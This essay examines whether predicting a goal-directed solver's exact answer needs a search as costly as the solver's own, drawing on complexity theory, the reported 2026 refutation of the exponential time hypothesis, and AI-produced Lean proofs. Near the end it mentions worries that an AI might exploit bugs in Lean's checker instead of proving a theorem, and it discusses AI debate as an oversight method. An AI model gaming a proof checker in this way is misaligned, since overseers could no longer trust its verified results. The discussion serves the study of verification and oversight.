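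Newell knew about counterexamples of this kind, and replied that his description is only an approximation. It is good for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of numbers, but poor for predicting what someone will know after a short time with a new set of mathematical axioms. A hard search problem is much more like the second case. Newell also notes that observers usually make these predictions by putting themselves in the agent's place and working out what they would do. An observer who can't factor a 270-digit number can't use this method to predict which factors an agent will find.

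Aaronson suggests that knowing an answer often means having a method that can answer a whole family of similar questions in a reasonable time. This would explain how someone can know how to multiply but not how to factor. But the same question can belong to several families. It is hard to tell whether 432,150 is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself) if we treat it as just another large number, but easy if we notice that it ends in 0. What a person knows therefore depends partly on whether they recognise that the question belongs to an easy family.

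The goal-only predictor can easily predict whether 34 will appear in the selection if it notices that 34 exceeds the target. For a number below the target, there may be no such shortcut.

Aaronson doesn't think his proposal solves the problem of logical omniscience. It relies on how running time grows with the size of the question, but an ordinary chessboard has a fixed size. Perfect play on it might take about 10^60 steps, far more than anyone could carry out, yet complexity theory counts any fixed number of steps as efficient. He replies that such absurdly large constants are rare enough in practice for the theory to remain a useful guide. For one particular list of 100 numbers, though, the theory can't provide an exact boundary between the consequences that are easy to compute and those that aren't.

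### Evidence that the solver will succeed

What the predictor infers from the checker holds only if the solver finds an acceptable answer. Yudkowsky says that knowing his friend's goal is not enough to make him confident they will reach the airport. He must also believe that the friend plans well enough and knows the city.

A search problem must also have an acceptable answer, or even the most skilled solver will fail. Finding out whether an answer exists can be about as hard as finding one. A solver's good record is useful evidence only if the earlier problems were similar. A solver who has succeeded on a thousand lists of small numbers may fail on a list of thirty-digit numbers.

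Newell's description also leaves out how fast the solver works, which the predictor needs to know. Someone with a pencil and someone with a thousand processors could have the same goal and know the same facts about a 270-digit number, but only the second could hope to factor it in ten days. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* uses Newell's idea to separate programs that gain knowledge from programs that only become more efficient. If practice cuts a solver's time from a century to an hour, its knowledge in Newell's sense may be unchanged, but we have much better reason to expect an answer.

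With the right information, predicting success can be far easier than predicting the answer. Weis's factorisation used the equivalent of roughly 1,100 graphics processors running for ten days. Someone who knew how many processors Weis had and how fast the software ran could have estimated when the job would finish without knowing any digit of either prime. But a goal-only predictor would not have this information about Weis's method.

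### Some shared properties are hard to establish

Even if the solver is sure to succeed, it can be hard to show that every acceptable answer has a particular property. For example, the task might be to select numbers from a list of positive numbers so that they add up to a target. Adding the target itself to any such list as an extra number guarantees that an acceptable selection exists, because the extra number works on its own. Combining it with any other number would overshoot the target.

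The next question is whether every acceptable selection contains the extra number. The answer is yes exactly when no selection from the original list reaches the target. With the short list and a target of 30, every acceptable selection contains the extra 30. With a target of 9, the selection 4 + 5 is acceptable and doesn't contain the extra 9. A fast method for answering this question on every list would therefore decide which of the original lists had a solution, and P would equal NP.

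In practice most solvers would notice the extra number and choose it. A predictor who guessed this would probably be right, but the guess would depend on knowing something about how solvers behave, not just on knowing their goal.

Sometimes a single observation is enough to predict part of the result. Suppose a solver has to house 1,001 pigeons in 1,000 pigeonholes and one nest box, with at most one pigeon in each. The nest box will be full, because 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes. Aaronson reports that in 2011, when programs that search for ways to make a logical formula true were given a formula for putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes, they would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Since the 1980s, researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time to establish that no arrangement works. So a predictor that recognises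 the general reason can learn something from the goal at once, while another with far more computing power may never learn it.

### Who needs the exact answer

The two sides agree about exact answers, since Arbital's remark about predicting Deep Blue's moves is an informal version of the reduction. They disagree about how often anyone needs to predict an exact answer.

The designers of a chess program need to know that it will try to win and will play well, but they don't need to predict its exact moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to agents that build other agents or modify their own code. Such an agent has to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do, so it must rely on more general facts about how the successor will act.

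Knowing that Kasparov will win does not help his opponent stop him. A company that expects a skilled attacker to break into its computers has a similar problem. It can take the computers offline without knowing how the attacker would get in, but it has to find the flaw to keep them running safely.

A language model in training also has to predict details. On Yudkowsky's list of factored numbers, it may predict with certainty that the next two numbers will have the right product, but the training procedure scores it on the probability it gives to the digits that come next.

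## The view that hardness results seldom bind a real predictor

A language model can be excellent at predicting text in general even if it can't factor. It would score badly on every line of Yudkowsky's list, but this would hardly affect its overall score, because very little of the text on the internet consists of factored numbers.

Some people who replied to Yudkowsky's 2023 post made a similar point. They accepted that predicting internet text perfectly would take far more than human intelligence, but thought we could infer little from this about any particular model, which may never come close to perfect prediction. One reply compared the task to predicting winning lottery numbers. Nobody can do that, but we can infer almost nothing about the people who try from how hard the task is.

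Another reply described a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. The encryption has to mix in random padding, or the player could encrypt all three moves and see which one matched. To win every round, the player would have to break the encryption, so perfect play is in one sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if we train a program on this game and it wins a third of the time, it has done no better than guessing, and we learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play.

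A predictor with limited computation will tend to use it where it improves the score most. If a writer makes the same arithmetic mistake every time, learning to reproduce the mistake takes little computation and improves many predictions. Factoring a large number takes far more computation and helps on only a handful of lines.

The reduction holds despite these arguments, since the program in the game still can't predict the encrypted moves. The claim is only that real predictors seldom run into this limit, or lose little when they do. Whether this is true depends on which problems agents solve and how hard those problems are in practice.

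### Ways around a hard problem

The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous Gwern, lists many reasons why complexity theory is a poor guide to what agents can do. Gwern was answering Ramez Naam, who had argued that AI would not suddenly become far more intelligent than people, because most interesting problems get much harder as they grow. Naam's example was computational chemistry, which is still difficult even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s.

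Gwern writes about what AI can achieve, not what an observer can predict. But the lower limit on a predictor's time, t ≥ pT − v, depends on T, the time the best method needs on the hardest inputs. If real inputs are easier, the predictor may need much less time.

Problems that are hard in the worst case can often be solved in practice. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and no known method is fast on every set. Yet researchers have found the shortest tour of one set of 85,900 cities, for which the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. Delivery companies routinely use such software to plan their routes. An observer who knows a company's stops and that it wants the shortest route could run similar software to find that route.

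A method can also be faster if it is designed for the inputs that occur in practice. Gwern's example is Timsort, a sorting method that works faster on lists that are already partly in order, as real lists often are. Another example is Jin and Mao's method for subset sum on lists of small numbers.

An approximate answer is often enough. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, which is an error of less than five kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre route. An observer could therefore closely estimate how much fuel a driver will need without finding the best route. But two tours of almost the same length can visit the cities in very different orders, so a good approximation may not help predict where the driver will be on a given day. Similarly, in subset sum, a selection that misses the target by one may share no numbers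 with the correct selection.

Sometimes people can change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way, but the owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A company that can't predict its drivers' routes could tell them which roads to take.

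Gwern points out that the US National Security Agency often doesn't need to solve the mathematical problem behind a cipher, because it can steal the private key, tamper with the hardware or exploit a mistake in the software. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. Similarly, someone could predict which key a codebreaker will find by bribing a person who already has it, but this relies on information that a predictor that knows only the codebreaker's goal doesn't have.

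Finally, a predictor can use better hardware or more of it. Weis's factorisation took about 30 GPU-years, but a company with 100,000 similar processors could in principle do the same work in under three hours. More hardware helps much less when the work grows exponentially. With Horowitz and Sahni's method for subset sum, every two numbers added to the list double the work. A million times as much computing power would therefore add only about 40 numbers to the longest manageable list. Gwern suggests that constant factors and extra resources can let one agent solve problems several times larger than another, but this is too optimistic for exponential methods on large inputs.

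Gwern also quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem in polynomial time. They would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours. Similarly, a predictor only has to match a particular solver, whose rules of thumb work on some inputs and fail on others. The problems that real solvers finish exclude most of the inputs that make the worst case so hard.

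The essay concludes that complexity classes "do not tightly bind outcomes", and that setting limits on an AI requires a much more detailed analysis of particular tasks and resources. That seems right, and it applies to predictors too. But the list contains very different kinds of help. Better methods and faster hardware make the search quicker, approximation settles for an inexact answer, and stealing a key requires access to someone who has it. None of them lets a goal-only predictor name the exact answer to a problem that is still hard after all the known shortcuts.

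### Most of the benefits of P = NP

Fortnow uses the name Optiland for a world where such problems are rare. In 2013 he published a book chapter about an imagined world in which P = NP, with great advances in medicine, translation and video generation. In a talk at Cambridge in February, Fortnow (2026) said that much of that world was coming true without P = NP, thanks to faster computers, better optimisation methods and AI, while cryptography remained secure.

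In 2022 Fortnow thought computers were a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. By November 2026 AI models were finding the proofs themselves. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they couldn't do already.

Much of Optiland depends on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. The leading method, conflict-driven clause learning, guesses whether a variable is true or false and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses that caused it, adds a rule that forbids that combination, and goes back to try another. In the worst case this can take exponential time. But Gwern cites a planning program that found a plan for one problem by solving a formula with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5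 seconds, without reversing a single guess.

If solvers like this are available to everyone, a goal-only predictor can often use one to find the answer before the agent announces it. The predictor has still done a search, so Optiland is consistent with the idea that prediction takes a search comparable to the solver's. But it suggests that the search often takes too little computation to notice, as with the six-number list.

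But the same tools also let solvers take on harder problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 open problems in mathematics, though Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. One of the settled problems was the unique games conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Suppose someone had learned a month earlier that OpenAI would publish a proof of the conjecture. They would have known what the proof had to establish, and a computer could have checked it, but to write the proof in advance they would have had to prove the conjecture themselves.

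Cryptography is the other exception, because its designers choose problems that are hard on typical inputs. This exception may shrink. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post of 25 November, Aaronson (2026) expected some of the algorithms AI discovers to break cryptosystems now in use. He was virtually certain that AI companies already had one or more major unpublished results in this area, though much less sure what they were.

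### The exponential time hypothesis

Arguments about predictors often rely on assumptions about how hard a problem is, and some of these assumptions failed in the autumn of 2026. The most famous of them concerned 3-SAT. An input to 3-SAT is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and each condition offers at most three ways to meet it. For example, one condition might be "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The task is to choose values for the variables that meet every condition.

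A 3-SAT problem with n variables has 2^n possible choices of values. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618^n steps. For 100 variables, that is roughly 8 × 10^20 steps, against more than 10^30 for trying every choice. Later researchers could hope to replace 1.618 with a smaller number, but the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, implied a limit somewhere above 1. It held that for some fixed c greater than zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest inputs.

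OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. John D. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that there was a simpler refutation by 28 November.

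The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. If we divide the exponent by n, the result gets closer and closer to zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c that someone proposes. Leaving aside a polynomial factor, OpenAI's method takes

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where the O stands for an unknown constant multiplier. The exponent falls very slowly compared with n. If we set the constant to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables, 0.66n for 2^100 variables and 0.13n for 2^10,000 variables. Monien and Speckenmeyer's exponent is about 0.69n at every size. So even with this generous choice of constant, the new method would overtake the one from 1985 only on formulas with about 2^85 variables, far more than any computer could store.

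The actual method is much worse than that. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate when its algorithm stops being a plain exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the formula), a number with more than 39,000 digits. The version in the main text does the same on any input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. So on any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm that refuted the hypothesis does no better than trying every possibility.

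Improvements to the new 3-SAT algorithm have not brought it near practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of similar design would gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Fortnow expects that no version of the new method will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice. Gwern's essay quotes a remark attributed to Alan Perlis, that for every polynomial-time algorithm you have, there is an exponential one he would rather run. Likewise, anyone with a real formula should still prefer conflict-driven clause learning, which takes exponential time in the worst case, to the new algorithm, which is subexponential but not polynomial.

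Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, uses the episode to question how computer scientists define efficiency. When Jack Edmonds called one of his methods efficient in 1965, he started from the dictionary, where the word meant adequate in operation or performance. Recht thinks complexity theorists have since become absorbed in their own mathematical puzzles and forgotten the practical problem. The dictionary's meaning is the one that matters for predicting a solver.

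### What the refutation leaves standing

The refutation doesn't show that P equals NP, because the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial. It also doesn't give faster methods for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so we can translate any such problem into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula may have far more variables than the original problem had parts. A straightforward translation of a list of 100 thirty-digit numbers needs a variable for almost every binary digit of every running total, which makes thousands of variables. Even with a small saving, solving a formula that large takes longer than using Horowitz and Sahni's method on the original 100 numbers. Computational Complexity notes that the refutation gives nothing new for subset sum or the travelling salesman problem for this reason. Subexponential methods for all of NP would require a much faster 3-SAT method,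 one that takes 2^(n^o(1)) steps.

A small change to a goal can determine whether the new method helps. The independent set problem, for example, is to choose as many people as possible from a group so that no two of them know each other. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists it among the problems that now have subexponential methods. But according to the same paper, no such method is known for several problems whose solutions must be connected, meaning that any chosen point can be reached from any other through chosen points. The natural way to express that condition uses about n × log n variables, and on a formula of that size the new bound is no better than exponential in n.

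Complexity theorists have already fallen back on a weaker assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider the hypothesis that no method solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. They prove that it is equivalent to a hypothesis Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, and that researchers can still use it to derive lower bounds for other problems in much the same way. With ε = 0.1 and a million variables, the hypothesis rules out a method whose exponent would be about 250,000 instead of a million. The refutation does not come close to providing such a method. So far the new hypothesis is only plausible, as the old one was once thought to be.

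### Hypotheses about easier problems

Two other assumptions had been disproved earlier in October, both about problems already in P. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers on a list that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and most experts believed that no method could do much better. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps by the textbook method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, reduced these step counts to n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 with a new way to compute selected entries in the product of two matrices. An Anthropic model had found the original result.

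These savings are real but tiny. On a list of a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new method for 3SUM would save less than 2% of the work even with no extra overhead. It would save half the work only on a list of about 2^1250 numbers or more. For shortest paths in a network with a million points, the saving would be about 0.7%.

The 3SUM problem shows how little the P versus NP question may matter to a predictor. Suppose an agent must pick three numbers that add up to zero from a list of a billion, and only one triple works. Checking the agent's announced choice takes two additions. Finding the triple by the textbook method takes about 10^18 steps, or more than thirty years at a billion steps a second. The problem is in P, so a proof that P = NP wouldn't narrow this gap between checking and finding, and a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't establish it. The evidence for the gap is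 that nobody has found a much faster method.

Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, explained why he believed these hypotheses in notes he wrote about two years before publishing them in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One reason was that many people had tried to find faster methods and failed. For P ≠ NP he had a second reason, which he found more convincing: a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. He regretted having no similar argument for the other hypotheses. Only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM, for example.

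Gasarch now suggests that people might assume instead that 3SUM can't be solved in much less than n^1.5 steps, at least until AI finds a slightly faster method. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.5 is about 3 × 10^13 steps. If a method that fast existed and had no large overheads, predicting the agent's choice would take hours instead of decades, but finding the triple would still take trillions of times as long as checking it.

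### A lower limit that AI did prove

AI models have also proved that some computations are hard. On 23 November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine the same products, but the permanent adds them all while the determinant subtracts half of them. A table with 20 rows has 20 factorial products, or about 2.4 × 10^18.

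The minus signs allow a shortcut, so the determinant is easy to compute even for large tables. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas, such as the determinant, that a computer can evaluate with polynomially many additions and multiplications. VNP is a larger class that contains the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of a table with n rows needs at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) additions and multiplications, where Ω again hides a constant. This grows faster than any polynomial in n, so the permanent is outside VP.

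The proven lower bound is still far below the number of operations the best known methods take. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound for a table with 1,024 rows is about three million operations. The best known methods take about 2^1024, a number with more than 300 digits.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the result in its title the most important of the year in the field, but explains that it doesn't settle P versus NP. The proof covers only methods that add and multiply, while ordinary programs can also do things like look at individual digits and choose what to do next. So the theorem limits only predictors that work entirely by adding and multiplying, and real predictors don't have to work that way.

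Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that he was 97% confident that P ≠ NP before the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, 95% confident afterward, and 96% confident after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. These changes are small for such dramatic results, but the refutation left 3-SAT far from polynomial time, and the new proofs don't apply to ordinary programs.

Aaronson and Fortnow disagree much more about when a proof might come. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow's view, published in Computational Complexity on 3 December, is that he won't see one in his lifetime, whether from people or machines. He had explained part of the difficulty in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). A fast method for finding a group of mutual friends wouldn't have to look through groups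 of people, but might compute some numbers from the whole network and get the answer from them in a way nobody expects. A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every such method. A good predictor of exact answers could likewise work without trying possibilities one by one.

### What a proof of P ≠ NP would tell a predictor

A proof that P ≠ NP would imply that, for an NP-complete problem such as subset sum, every deterministic polynomial-time predictor fails on infinitely many inputs that have an acceptable answer. No single input would make every predictor fail, since for any input there is a program with the answer stored in it. The proof might not show which inputs were hard or how common they were. It could leave open the possibility that one predictor handles every list with fewer than a trillion numbers.

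The claim that a predictor needs a search comparable to the solver's is much stronger. It concerns inputs of a particular kind and size, and requires that no available method finds the answer in much less time than the solver takes. Supporting it takes evidence of how well the best methods do on inputs like the solver's. Such evidence exists for factoring, because people have spent decades improving the methods and testing them on numbers like those on RSA's list. For a new problem that few people have studied, the absence of a fast method may only mean that nobody has looked very hard.

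The date of the evidence also matters. Someone who used the exponential time hypothesis in September 2026 to argue that predicting an agent must take a lot of computation was relying on a false assumption. Their conclusion about a particular agent could still have been right. A formula with 10,000 variables that no solver could handle in September was just as hard in November, because the new algorithm would only have tried every possible choice on it.

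These refutations therefore don't give practical support to the view that hardness results seldom bind. Ordinary solvers that handle formulas with millions of variables are better evidence for it, and they were available before October. On the other side, every known method still fails on some problems, such as factoring numbers much longer than Weis's. The claim that such a problem can't be solved in practice could also turn out to be false, if someone has a better method and hasn't published it.

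## Whether the answer can be checked cheaply

The lower limit on a predictor's time, t ≥ pT − v, is no use if v, the time a check takes, is as large as pT. Checking the lists and products discussed so far took only a few additions or one multiplication, but many answers are harder to check.

A checker matters most when the predictor is usually wrong. Suppose the solver always gives the same answer to a given input. If a predictor always gives that answer too, t must be at least T even without a checker, because anyone who wants the answer can run the predictor. A predictor that uses fresh randomness on each run and is right 60% of the time is nearly as useful. If someone runs it 200 times, the most common answer will be right with probability above 99%. But if the predictor is right only 1% of the time, and gives some wrong answers more often than that, nobody can pick out its correct guesses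 without a checker.

### Programs that halt

In 2022 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argued that people are too quick to assume that checking is easier than finding. They get this idea from problems in NP, which by definition have answers that are easy to check. He thought they should draw only the much less impressive conclusion that checking is easier than finding when a problem's answers are easy to check.

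His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy, since an empty program halts. But no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. The proof resembles the one about the program D. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that gives its own text to the checker, then loops forever if the checker outputs "halts" and stops if it outputs "doesn't halt". The checker would be wrong about this program in either case.

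Someone who replied to Wentworth gave an example closer to factoring. Anyone can choose two large primes and multiply them. But someone who sees only a 270-digit number knows no practical way to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes, other than factoring it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a checker doesn't have to settle every case. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a twelve-inch pile is easy to make and easy to approve. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the person who ordered it can ask for a taller one. Someone who asks for a program that halts can likewise reject any program that might not halt.

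This is a good answer for someone commissioning work, but a predictor can't reject the solver's answer. If the solver writes a program that nobody can show to halt, the predictor has to name that program. Someone guessing and checking would discard the correct guess, because it would fail the check. So p in the bound has to be the probability that a guess is correct and the checker can confirm it. If a predictor is right 1% of the time, but the checker can confirm only half of its correct guesses, then p is 0.5%, and the predictor's minimum time is about half as long.

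In Wentworth's example, the bound is trivial because T is almost zero. Any programmer can quickly write a program that halts. Predicting which one the solver will write is hard only because so many programs halt.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, defended the idea that checking is no harder than finding. She pointed out that P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions, and that anyone who wants to prove an answer can choose the most convenient kind of proof. If some method finds a proof whenever one exists and reports failure otherwise, a checker can ignore any proof it receives and run that method itself. Checking therefore never has to take more computation than finding. A stronger claim is that for some questions checking takes far less.

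Kosoy's argument gives an upper bound on v, but the bound is too high to help with prediction. If the checker repeats the whole search, v is about as large as T. The argument about predictors needs a problem whose solution takes much less computation to check than to find, and Wentworth is right that we can't take this for granted.

### Faults that nobody has noticed

Wentworth and Christiano then argued about answers that look right but have hidden faults. Wentworth said that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. He also said that writing a secure program takes less effort than confirming that someone else's program has no security holes. Christiano replied that writers make mistakes too. He agreed it is hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but said it is usually easy to confirm a correct report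 of one. He thought a more helpful example would be a hole that was hard to recognise even after someone had reported it.

Wentworth answered that the lack of known examples was very weak evidence that none exist, since people would mostly miss them. Christiano replied that we can look for faults that take one hour to recognise, or ten, or a hundred. In software we can also settle a dispute by carrying out the attack. He had looked at some entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden flaws, and thought that laypeople could recognise a flaw fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Another participant objected that someone who can confirm each reported fault still can't confirm that no faults remain.

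In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* and the discussion below it, Wentworth argues that most real-world problems are outside NP. He can't write a procedure that determines which fridge is best by his long-term values. If a hundred workers each build one part of a product and it fails, a worker may not be able to tell whether his part was at fault. A reader of a biology paper often can't tell from the paper whether its result is correct.

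One reply was that choosing a fridge is not a computational problem at all. Counting all the ways to make a logical formula true is probably outside NP, but it can be done slowly by trying every possibility, whereas nobody can describe even a slow method for finding the fridge that best fits Wentworth's values. Someone who knows only that a shopper wants the best fridge therefore has no way to check the choice, as with the composer who wants to write a beautiful song.

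### Good enough and best

We can check that a delivery route is shorter than 1,000 km just by adding up its distances, but to check that it is the shortest possible route, we have to rule out all the others. The same is true of checking that a selection from a list is the shortest possible.

Sometimes a route can be shown to be the shortest without comparing it with every alternative. Suppose four towns are at the corners of a square with sides of 10 km, so the diagonals are about 14 km. The route around the square is 40 km long. Any round trip through all four towns uses two roads at each town, and those two roads add up to at least 20 km. The total for the four towns is therefore at least 80 km. This counts each road twice, so every round trip is at least 40 km, and the route around the square is the shortest.

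On larger maps this kind of bound is usually less than the length of the shortest tour. Software can then split the tours into cases, such as those that use a certain road and those that don't, and prove a better bound for each. But the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of towns.

No known way of proving that a tour is the shortest keeps the proof short for every map. If one did, every true claim that no tour is under 1,000 km would also have a short proof, made up of the shortest tour, which might be 1,040 km, and the proof that it is the shortest. Because the travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, there would also be a short proof whenever no selection of numbers from a list adds up to a given target. Whether such proofs always exist is the NP versus co-NP question. Most complexity theorists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

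A predictor could therefore predict the solver's tour correctly without anyone being able to confirm it. The reduction still works because it is easy to compare the lengths of two tours. Suppose a predictor uses fresh randomness on each run and outputs the shortest tour with probability 1% on every map. Someone could run it 500 times and keep the shortest tour it produced. As with subset sum, the chance that all 500 runs fail is under 1%. So a fast predictor would provide a fast method that almost always finds the shortest tour, though nobody could be certain that it had succeeded on any particular map.

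This doesn't work if two answers are hard to compare, as chess moves often are. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied generalised chess, in which the board can be any size, with no limit on the length of a game. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win is complete for exponential time. This means that an exponential-time method can solve the problem, and that every other problem such a method can solve reduces to it. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that no polynomial-time method exists, which we only believe for subset sum.

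Checking a chess move is also hard. To confirm that a move wins, we have to know that White can win from the new position whatever Black does. If White has a forced win in 20 moves and Black has 30 possible replies each time, a complete plan has to cover 30^19 (about 10^28) sequences of replies. Many of them lead to the same positions, so the plan could be shorter, but no known way of writing it is always short enough to check quickly.

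Someone who knows only that a chess program's goal is to play the best move may be unable to find or recognise that move. If a predictor is right 1% of the time, its correct guesses are useful only to someone who can tell them from the wrong ones.

### Help from the solver

A solver can make checking easier by supplying a certificate, which is extra information that confirms the answer. For example, someone who claims that a number is the product of two primes can supply the primes. A programmer can supply a proof that a program halts, and the checker can reject any proof that is too long to read.

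A checker can also ask the solver questions. Suppose someone claims that two balls have different colours, and the person checking the claim is colour-blind. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The claimant can answer easily if the balls look different, but can only guess if they look the same, with about one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row.

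In an interactive proof, a checker confirms an answer by asking a solver random questions. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, proved that a fast checker can do this for any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The checker can therefore confirm that no shorter tour exists, or confirm the result of a generalised chess game if the number of moves can't exceed some polynomial in the size of the board. If it can question two solvers who can't communicate with each other, it can confirm the chess result even without that limit. But answering the questions may take the solvers far more computation than finding a tour or a move.

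In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that people could check the answers of advanced AI systems by having two of them debate. In the chess example, one system claims that White can force a win, and the other tries to refute it by choosing Black's replies. The person judging the debate then has to follow only one sequence of 20 moves instead of 10^28 sequences. This is reliable if both systems play perfectly. If the second system fails to find Black's best defence, the judge may accept a false claim.

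These methods help people who already have the solver's answer. They help a goal-only predictor only if it can supply the certificate or answer the questions itself. The predictor might name the right tour, but nobody could confirm it if that required a proof only the solver had.

### A proof that took months to find and minutes to check

Mathematical proofs are certificates, and since 2026 AI systems have been producing very long ones. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one whose every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, often with a program called Lean. Finding a formal proof of a given statement within a certain number of lines is therefore a search problem with a reliable checker.

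On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, which is 17.4 million lines long according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and *Quanta Magazine* reported that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated work.

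Checking the proof was much faster. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a checker called con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, or about three and a half hours of work for a single thread. An independent checker called nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, or about 37 thread-hours. These times exclude compiling the 175,187 files of code and exporting the proof in a form the checkers can read.

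Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines and posted this shorter version five days later, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein's full check of it took five hours, but it used six checkers, some of them much slower than con-leche.

An observer who knew in October that Alpöge would prove the hypothesis could have recognised a correct proof within hours, but to write one in advance they would have had to solve a problem that had been open since 1859.

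Such a check is only as reliable as the checker. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that powerful AI models led to a short spike in the bugs people found in Lean's kernel (the small central program that has to approve every proof) and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had never seen one do this without being asked. In response, he created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

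Aaronson also thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws, but saw no sign that this had happened. On the day Alpöge released the proof, he noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several results without one had been retracted.

### The statement still needs a human reader

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) considers such a mismatch a more serious problem than bugs in Lean.

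The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers solve a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Buzzard shows two lines of code that seem to express this but use a type of number that includes zero in Lean. The coded statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Lean would reject any attempted proof of this statement, but a different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and a valid proof would then show very little.

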